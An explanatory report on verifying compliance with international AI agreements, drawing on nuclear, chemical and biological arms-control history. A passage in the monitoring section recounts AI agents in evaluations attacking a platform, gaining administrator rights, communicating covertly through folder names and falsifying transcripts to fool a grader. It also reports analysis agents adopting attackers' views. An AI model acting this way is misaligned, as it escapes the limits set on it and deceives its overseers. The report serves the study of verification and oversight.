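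Grimes's formula also differs from the simple one above. It treats the chance that somebody leaks in a year as a rate, which can never exceed one per year, so the chance of exposure within the first year cannot exceed 63%, even with a million conspirators. The two formulas nearly agree for small groups and small leak rates, so the difference matters less here than the estimates of p. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the equations for groups whose size changes, without changing the results for groups of constant size.

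In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) disputes Grimes's estimates of p. For PRISM, Grimes used the agency's total staff of 30,000, although far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If only 300 knew, the estimate of p would be a hundred times higher, at about 0.04%. Hagen also objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which makes p look too high because it leaves out the unknown number that never did. The first error makes the estimate too low and the second makes it too high, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. Grimes acknowledged both problems but considered the estimates conservative. They are better read as a warning that p could plausibly be very small.

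Hagen also shows that a leak can fail to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the agency's access to customers' data in 2006, seven years before Snowden, but his account had little effect. Snowden succeeded because he had documents. This is less of a problem for a verifier than for the public, because an inspector who receives a credible tip can ask to visit the site. But the inspector must be able to tell the tip from a rumour and gain access to the site.

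### When people do not decide independently

The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, but colleagues share an employer, a government and often a belief in the project. Suppose each of 500 people has an average 1% chance of leaking in a given year, but this average covers two equally likely situations. In one, people feel free to talk and each has a 2% chance. In the other, the state has frightened them so much that nobody will ever talk. The chance of a leak within a year is then about 50%, instead of the 99% the formula gives, and waiting longer hardly raises it.

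Organisations can also divide a project so that few people understand it. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and most of them did not know what they were making. If 500 people work on a hidden AI project, but only 20 know that it is forbidden and each of them has a 0.1% chance per year of disclosing it, the chance of a deliberate disclosure is about 2% per year. The other 480 still know things that may contradict the declaration. Interviewing people about their ordinary work is therefore a better way to detect a divided project than waiting for someone to come forward.

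The formula also shows how much a verifier can learn from a lack of reports. Suppose, as in the earlier example of repeated searches, that there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden project. If 500 people would know about it and each would have a 0.1% chance of telling the verifier within a year, a year without reports lowers the 20% to about 13%. If only 50 people would know, it falls to 19%. A lack of calls to a hotline is therefore weak evidence that no project exists, unless the verifier has good reason to think that many people would know about one and would feel able to call.

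### Secrets that came out and secrets that lasted

In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* published photographs and a detailed description of Israel's secret nuclear weapons work, supplied by Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the nuclear centre near Dimona. American experts had visited the centre several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant where Israel extracted plutonium. Foreign governments already suspected that Israel had the bomb, but Vanunu's account suggested that it had many more warheads than most outsiders had thought. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him before the article appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

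Vanunu's case shows how much one person can reveal and why so few try. The plant had operated for about two decades before he spoke, and anyone there who was thinking of following him could see how he had been punished.

The Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 while secretly expanding its work on them, in a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they had no detailed account from a senior insider until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In Britain, roughly 10,000 people worked at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and the public learned of its main achievement only in 1974. But at least one of the staff, John Cairncross, had passed secrets to Moscow during the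 war.

These cases suggest that thousands of people can keep a secret for a decade or more, at least in wartime or in a police state. They don't show how often people succeed, because such a list includes only secrets that eventually came out and so misses the ones that lasted longest. For the same reason, a verifier who used famous whistleblowers to estimate the chance of a leak would be far too optimistic.

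### As AI does more of the work

All of these calculations depend on the number of people who know, and AI may reduce it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). By September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

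None of these figures measures how many people have to know about a project, and a company may use the extra output to do more work with the same staff. But a cheat would have a strong reason to keep the team small instead. If people can produce four times as much, a project that once needed 500 people could manage with 125. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 39% to 12%. A team of 50, a tenfold reduction, would bring it to 5%. The cheat could also choose the most loyal people for the smaller team, which would lower p as well as n.

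Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain in an organisation even if AI did all the engineering, including its leaders and the workers who build and maintain data centres. AI agents cannot yet replace the crews that install electrical transformers, for example. As the number of researchers falls, verifiers will need to put more effort into reaching builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. Current protections for AI whistleblowers often leave these groups out.

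AI agents might also report violations. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train the AI agents that do their engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Scher and Thiergart think that, given a few years of research, AI systems like those of 2024 could probably be designed to refuse to violate international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult for more capable systems. A developer that wanted to cheat could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but whoever did so would be another potential whistleblower.

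Ten thousand AI agents would not be equivalent to ten thousand human witnesses, however. If the agents are copies of the same model, they will tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a method of keeping one quiet would probably work on all of them.

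## What continuous monitoring of all key people and systems would have to establish

A verifier that cannot rely on people to report secret projects could instead monitor every key person and system around the clock. The argument is that nobody could then start such a project without the verifier knowing. The highest AI Assurance Level depends partly on this kind of monitoring.

The argument works like a proof by induction. If the verifier's record is complete when monitoring begins, and the monitors capture every change after that, the record stays complete for as long as the monitoring lasts. Nuclear inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record, since a checked starting point, of where everything in scope is and what has happened to it.

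For example, inspectors might count 40 canisters of plutonium in a vault, seal its only door and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact a year later and the recording shows that nobody went in, they know the vault still holds 40 canisters without counting again. But if a 41st canister was in another building all along, neither the seal nor the camera would reveal it.

The reasoning is valid, so everything depends on the premises. To rely on it for an AI project, a verifier would have to establish seven things:

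- The list of key people and systems was complete when monitoring began.
- Nobody and nothing off the list can do the forbidden work.
- The monitors cover every channel that the work could use.
- The sensors and records are sound.
- The monitoring has no gaps in time.
- Somebody can interpret what the monitors collect.
- The response comes soon enough to matter.

### Who and what goes on the list

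The list of key people and systems is itself a declaration, so the verifier must know that the list is complete before it can rely on monitoring to show that nothing else is missing. Better cameras do not help, because the verifier still needs a complete list to decide where to put them.

Independent records can help, but checking a staff list against scientific papers or tax records would still miss a team that works under another company's name.

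A verifier can identify key people by starting from the known supply of chips and listing everyone who can log in to them or physically reach them. This list is much easier to check than a company's opinion of who matters, but any error in the chip count carries over to it. If 20,000 chips are missing from the sales records, the people who use them will be missing from the list.

A real test of such a list took place in August 2026, after AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked the Hugging Face platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators also had a copy of a message board that the agents had secretly set up. They picked 100 messages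 at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts.

OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. METR concluded that its transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because one of the 100 messages remained untraced, the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim of about 95% or more.

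This applies the auditor's reversed test to messages instead of bank payments. The agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board before OpenAI copied the board, so the test was not fully independent. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted much, but could not rule it out.

A list that is complete today can also become too short, because it depends on assumptions about what the forbidden work requires. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. Suppose a forbidden model needs 10,000 chips, and the verifier monitors every site with more than 1,000. If better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, about 370 chips will be enough after three years, and one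 unmonitored site could do the work. A list of people can become too short in the same way. As AI agents take over more of the programming, someone who was left off the list may become able to run a project.

### Watching the gates

The best precedent for round-the-clock monitoring at a factory is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike. From 1988, American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gates day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing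 missile.

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's missile factory for up to 13 years. They could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and up to eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened. They did not need to enter the workshops, because a missile more than 15 metres long could only leave the factory in a vehicle large enough for them to examine.

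Monitoring the gates at Votkinsk let inspectors verify that no SS-20s were leaving the plant, but it could not show that the Soviet Union had no second factory elsewhere. To check for one, the United States depended on satellites, other inspections and its own intelligence.

A data centre has many more ways for information to leave, including USB sticks and network cables, and some channels may not look like channels. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its evaluations from one another, but they shared a service for downloading software. METR found that the agents could communicate by creating folders in this service's cache and putting their messages in the folder names. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. A monitor on this main message board would have missed another board, which had started about five hours earlier in a different part of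 the same service, and the files that some agents passed through outside websites.

A company can also leave a whole category of activity unmonitored. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring had not covered training runs. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training runs of its most capable models.

### When the people or systems under watch can reach the sensor

Monitoring fails if its subjects can change what it records. The agents in the Hugging Face incident believed an automated grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. They succeeded in at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, or about 7%. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had intercepted the command and supplied its own output.

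The falsified entries that METR found were all small, obvious experiments. None hid a serious action, but METR acknowledged that skilful tampering might leave nothing to find. A tamper-evident log would not have solved this, because the entries were false when the system wrote them, rather than altered afterwards.

A sensor should be out of reach of the person or program it monitors. The inspectors at Votkinsk measured vehicles with their own equipment instead of asking the plant what had left. An AI verifier would similarly want to place recorders outside the computers that the agents use and compare the recordings with something physical, such as electricity use.

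### How a gap breaks the record

The inductive argument fails if monitoring misses any change, so small chances of failure add up. If the monitors have a 99.9% chance of capturing every change on a given day, and days are independent, the chance of capturing every change for a year is about 69%. Most missed changes would be trivial, but the verifier cannot know which ones were. The verifier can start again with a full recount if it can find everything that needs to be counted.

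Iran shows how hard continuous monitoring can be. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the International Atomic Energy Agency's access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Cameras continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings and removed the cameras in 2022. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*, losing access to one workshop, at Karaj, had already damaged the agency's continuity of knowledge in 2021.

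Inspectors could still measure the uranium until June 13, 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined on June 22, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. That included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which contains enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. A year after the attacks, the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of any of it. In November 2025, it had told its member states that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the affected sites, PBS reported.

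Iran declared an enrichment plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit the next day, but bombing began before they could. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, as of November 13, 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe that it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. For another part of that complex, the agency relied on satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had kept its most enriched uranium but could not show what the vehicles carried.

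The parties disagree about who is responsible for the gap in monitoring. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The EU has told the agency's board that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026) reports Iran's ambassador's reply that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, since the attacks had disrupted the monitoring. The attacks did end the inspections, and Iran's refusal of access has prolonged the gap, but the monitoring record is equally incomplete whoever caused it.

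If inspectors return, some parts of the record will be easier to repair than others. They have a checked total for the 60% uranium, so they can weigh what Iran shows them and compare the two. If they found only 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would hold about 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb, and they would have to work out whether it was buried under rubble or hidden. They have no recent total for centrifuges, because no inspector has been able to count what the workshops made since February 2021. Iran would have to declare its centrifuges again, and the agency would have to test that declaration for completeness from the beginning.

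### Reading what the monitors collect

A complete record is useless if nobody can understand it. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation often ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The three investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

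METR calls the analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. An analysis agent suggested that this was less worrying than it seemed because the message board had approved it, but the board consisted of other attackers. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

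Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well AI models find misbehaviour in transcripts that people had already labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task's scoring, but only about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable for work that requires catching almost every case.

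Suppose a million transcripts include 100 from a hidden project. An auditor with these error rates would flag 80 of the 100, along with about 50,000 innocent ones. One of the 80 might be enough to expose the project, but human reviewers would have to open more than 600 flagged transcripts, on average, for each one from the project, and they would have to recognise it.

People who know a site well can also misread it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They work at the plant every day, can go almost anywhere without notice and can read the operator's maintenance records. Even so, in March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick held back the pressurised water.

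The acid had been corroding the lid for years. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that inspectors knew about the deposits it left but did not recognise how serious they were. The operator had also misled the regulator about the lid's condition, and later agreed to pay $28 million. This happened at a declared plant of a familiar design, with inspectors on site, whereas an inspector in an AI laboratory would have to interpret work that changes every few months.

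### Acting before it is too late

Monitoring prevents a violation only if detecting it, understanding it, agreeing on a response and carrying it out together take less time than the violation itself. At the rate calculated earlier, 60,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. If detecting the run took three days, analysts needed ten more to understand it and governments then took two weeks to agree on a response, the response would come on day 27. By then somebody could have copied the finished model to another country.

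The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. But in October 2026, sixteen months after the bombing of Iran began, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was still using the UN Security Council to ask Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

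Parties can save time by agreeing beforehand on some responses to monitoring failures. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach explicit assumptions to their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. Under such a rule, a company could no longer cite a clean audit that assumed working monitors once those monitors failed. An agreement could go further and require the affected chips to stop until the monitors work again. This would make sabotage less attractive, but an honest company would also lose money whenever a sensor broke.

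### Seven conditions together

Suppose the verifier is 95% confident in each of the seven conditions. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the verifier would need about 99.3% confidence in each condition.

The 70% is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that the declaration is complete. A declaration can be complete even if the cameras are broken, because the party may have nothing to hide. In the earlier example, one state in five has a hidden project. If monitoring exposes the project whenever all seven conditions hold, and never otherwise, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden project from 20% to about 7%.

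Conditions are rarely independent, however. The possible range is easy to work out:

| Confidence in each condition | All seven hold, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |

The chance that all seven conditions hold is highest when they all fail on the same occasions and lowest when they never fail together. Suppose one firm supplies the sensors, stores the recordings and writes the software that interprets them, so that a single flaw would disable all three. If the three conditions that depend on them always fail together, the chance that all seven hold rises to 77%, because failures then occur on fewer occasions. But when the flaw appears, the verifier has no backup. The war in Iran similarly ended inspections, interrupted the record and delayed any response.

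Deliberate cheating is a bigger problem for the calculation. The 95% might be how often a sensor works when nobody is attacking it, but a cheat will study all seven conditions and attack the weakest. If that condition has only a 60% chance of surviving the attack, the chance that all seven hold is at most 60%. A verifier with money for one improvement should usually spend it on the weakest condition, which in most cases will be the list of key people and systems.

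### What monitoring gives away

Even an honest party may refuse monitoring on this scale because of what it would reveal. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base. Harack and colleagues regard this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the trade-off explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

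Suppose openness is scored from 0 to 100. The verifier needs at least 60 to catch cheating in time, but anything above 50 exposes the declaring party to more danger than the agreement is worth. The two sides cannot agree, even if both would prefer to have the limit. If engineers find a way to give the verifier the same confidence at 40, an agreement becomes possible.

The United States faced this trade-off while negotiating the INF Treaty. It had wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere in the Soviet Union, but dropped the demand in 1987, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right at sensitive American sites. Monitoring the gates at Votkinsk was acceptable because it revealed much less, but it also provided much weaker evidence that no undeclared factory existed.

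Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. If two rival states exchange records of how they use their chips, better AI tools for analysing those records help each side spot violations, but also infer the other's training methods. The states then remove detail from the records to protect those methods, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more access, and the dispute over access starts again.

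This risk is serious when the verifier takes detailed records away, because it can analyse them years later with tools that nobody foresaw. The risk is much smaller if only an agreed answer leaves, as in the sealed computing facility described earlier. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) favours arrangements of this kind, partly because both sides can inspect a program in full beforehand, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a version of this arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

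A yes-or-no answer every month for ten years is 120 bits, about as much data as a fifteen-letter word. But Harack warns that the commercial hardware behind such demonstrations may not withstand a determined attack by a country like the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, he would use a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee.

Narrow answers are also a particular problem for completeness, because a program checks only what somebody thought to ask about. It can check whether any declared chip took part in a forbidden training run, but it will not detect a locked corridor that is missing from the building plans, which a person walking through the building might notice.

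That is the argument for embedded auditors, who work inside the organisation and have been vetted by both sides. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's investigation at OpenAI worked similarly. The investigators read unredacted transcripts and put more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 excerpts. METR said publicly that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

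Embedded auditors can become too close to their hosts. METR admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. For much the same reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Rotating auditors at AI companies would help too, although each replacement would need time to learn how the company works. Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's citizens with their most sensitive secrets, however carefully they vet them.

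One-way data links address a different fear, that monitoring equipment will give attackers a way in. The simplest is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the data centre's end and a receiver at the other. Sensor readings can leave the data centre, but nobody can send a command back along the fibre. The link doesn't limit what the readings reveal, so the parties still have to agree on which readings to send.

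### Watching people

Even with better engineering, continuous monitoring would face the objection that people have a right not to live under constant surveillance. To cover every channel, a verifier would have to monitor key staff even at home, because a researcher could rent chips remotely from there. The monitoring would also record their families, their doctors and anyone else they talked to.

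Courts already limit much milder monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his right to a private life, partly because Romanian judges had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether it could have used less intrusive means. An agreement that put thousands of people under permanent monitoring would need a far stronger justification.

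Whoever controls the recordings could also abuse them. A company could use them to find union organisers, and a government could use them to find critics or anyone who had spoken to the inspectors. Such abuse would weaken the whistleblower programmes that the verifier also depends on. An international agreement might even give a police state a respectable excuse for surveillance.

Safeguards can reduce these dangers. An independent body could hold the recordings, open them only after an alarm and delete them after a fixed period. The rules could limit monitoring to workplaces and work accounts. There is a precedent at American nuclear plants, where staff with unescorted access accept background checks, random drug tests and observation of their behaviour at work. They know the rules before they take the job and can challenge a decision to bar them.

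Each safeguard reduces the verifier's coverage, but monitoring private life would probably add little to what the verifier could learn from watching chips. A researcher at home can write code or plan a secret project, but training a large model still takes a great deal of computing power. A verifier that has accounted for the chips therefore doesn't need to monitor researchers at home. If it hasn't accounted for them, home monitoring would still add little, because the people working on an undeclared project would not be on the list of people to monitor.

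## How much doubt is tolerable: Iraq, Syria and limits on AI

No verifier will be certain that all seven conditions hold, so it has to decide despite its doubts. It can err by accepting a declaration that omits something important or by rejecting one that is complete. A verifier that demands more proof will be fooled less often, but it will turn away more honest parties that cannot supply the proof.

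The amount of doubt a verifier should accept depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the chance that the declaration is incomplete, A the cost of wrongly accepting it and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Rejection is the better choice when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means:

p > R / (A + R)

If overlooking a hidden project would be nine times as bad as punishing an innocent state, the verifier should reject the declaration when p is above 10%. In the earlier example, a clean result from continuous monitoring left a 7% chance of a hidden project, so this verifier would accept. A second verifier that agreed about all the evidence but put the ratio at nineteen to one would set its threshold at 5% and reject.

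### Iraq's missing weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some of these weapons and hid others, as it did with its nuclear programme. That summer it secretly destroyed most of what it had hidden and left few usable records. It admitted this in March 1992, but by then nobody could confirm the quantities.

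Iraq kept lying about biological weapons until 1995. Inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which feeds bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into weapons, and handed over boxes of documents it had kept at a chicken farm. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. The documents helped them confirm that the programmes had existed, but not that the weapons had been destroyed.

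The inspectors left in 1998. A new UN inspectorate, UNMOVIC, started work in November 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, and Iraq gave it a declaration of about 12,000 pages. By March 2003 its inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpile. But UNMOVIC also needed more than 170 pages for *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), its account of the questions that were still open. They included:

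- **Chemical bombs.** Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 in its war with Iran, but an air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.
- **Anthrax.** Iraq said that it had destroyed its whole stock in 1991. UNMOVIC presumed that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.
- **VX, a nerve agent.** Iraq said that it had dumped 1.5 tonnes in 1991, but it could not show how much had gone into the ground.
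- **Mustard gas shells.** Iraq said that it had lost about 550 of them after the Gulf War.

American and British leaders treated such gaps as weapons Iraq still had. Blix warned the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes existed, though he did not rule it out.

Gaps like these are weak evidence that a state still has weapons when it is known to have destroyed some without records. In a hypothetical group of 200 states in Iraq's position, 100 kept their weapons and 100 secretly destroyed them. If all 100 that kept weapons have a gap in their accounts, and so do 90 of those that destroyed them, 190 states have a gap and 100 of these have weapons. Finding a gap therefore raises the chance that a state has weapons from 50% to only about 53%. Iraq's denials were no more informative, because a state would deny having weapons in either case. People's conclusions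 depended mainly on the probability they started from, and Iraq's earlier lies had given them good reason to start high.

The United States and its allies invaded on March 20, 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which they set up to search for the weapons, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production, and thought Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk biological agents too. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to restart some of this work once sanctions ended, and had been reluctant to dispel all doubt because he wanted to deter Iran.

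Iraqi scientists later told the group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too afraid of him to say so. UNMOVIC had therefore been right to disbelieve Iraq's account of how it destroyed the anthrax, even though the anthrax no longer existed. A false explanation for a missing item does not prove that the item still exists.

The survey's own search was incomplete. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, some of which injured soldiers. All were made before 1991, and they were not the active arsenal that the invading governments had described. Iraq's declaration was therefore incomplete as a record of the chemical shells left in the country, but its central claim, that it had no active programme, was true, and this was the claim relevant to a government deciding whether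 to go to war.

A third option was to keep inspecting before accepting or rejecting the declaration. Iraq had begun to dig up bombs and fragments at a site where it said it had destroyed them, and had proposed testing the soil where it said it had dumped VX and anthrax. Blix told the Security Council on March 7 that the key remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. Supporters of the invasion replied that Iraq was cooperating only because an army stood at its border, and that the army could not wait there indefinitely. Keeping it there would have been difficult, but a few more months of waiting would have done far less harm than a war that killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

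### Syria's undeclared weapons

For years, Syria also denied having chemical weapons. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month. In October it submitted a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention. Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), and 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025).

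Some governments were soon satisfied. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Canada, its main partners and the OPCW had all assessed the declaration as "pretty accurate", though the witness also wanted some details clarified. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. The next month John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out". The OPCW eventually verified the destruction of all 1,300 tonnes on Syria's list, but its finding covered only what Syria had declared.

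The OPCW had doubts by April 2014, when it set up a team to test whether Syria's declaration was complete. Syria said that many of the original documents did not exist or could not be obtained, so the team had to rely on other evidence. OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* lists more than 70 interviews, 40 site visits and 160 samples. Syrian officials attended all the interviews up to 2021 and received copies of the recordings, which probably discouraged interviewees from contradicting the government.

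Even so, the questioning led Syria to amend its declaration 17 times by September 2023, adding a production facility, four research facilities, research on five more chemical warfare agents and several thousand munitions. The OPCW still could not verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients. From April 2021 Syria refused to give the team's lead technical expert a visa, and the formal consultations stopped.

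Each amendment made Syria's declaration more complete but also gave inspectors another reason to doubt the rest of it. Voluntary corrections are consistent with honesty, but Syria mostly added items after inspectors had found evidence of them. Its amendments may therefore be better evidence of what the inspectors could detect than of what Syria had.

The most direct evidence came from attacks. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024) notes, "Chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed." By then investigators had attributed nine attacks to Syria's armed forces. Chlorine attacks are weaker evidence of a hidden stockpile, because chlorine has many ordinary uses, but investigators also found Syria responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, years after it had supposedly given up all its sarin. This evidence was convincing,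 but it came only after the sarin had killed people.

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes the situation in May 2026. Besides 26 declared locations, more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, roughly a sixth of the total, and thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. Of 26 issues the OPCW had raised since 2014, 19 were still open.

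That month inspectors visited several high-priority undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical munitions and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the finds included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. In early November they identified what they believe to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

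These discoveries confirm that the old declaration was incomplete, but they don't yet account for the missing hundreds of tonnes. Even a cooperative government cannot always correct the record. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that had been reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The undeclared bombs and rockets make it hard to believe Russia's claim to the Security Council in September that the OPCW had artificially prolonged the dispute for more than ten years to put pressure on Syria.

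Acting on Syria's declaration was still sensible in 2013, because it put 1,300 tonnes of chemicals beyond the reach of a government that was willing to use them. The mistake was to speak as if the declaration covered everything. The OPCW avoided this by destroying the declared chemicals while leaving open whether the declaration was complete, and a verifier in a similar position can usually do the same.

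### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven, down from about twenty a few years earlier. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than figures worked out by technical experts.

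In an invented example, there are 50 suspicious tremors a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors chose at random, three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have about a 55% chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 6% and 14%. In practice, inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But a scientist could calculate these percentages and still not know whether 28% was enough, because that depends on how much harm a secret test would do and how much an inspector might learn about Soviet defences.

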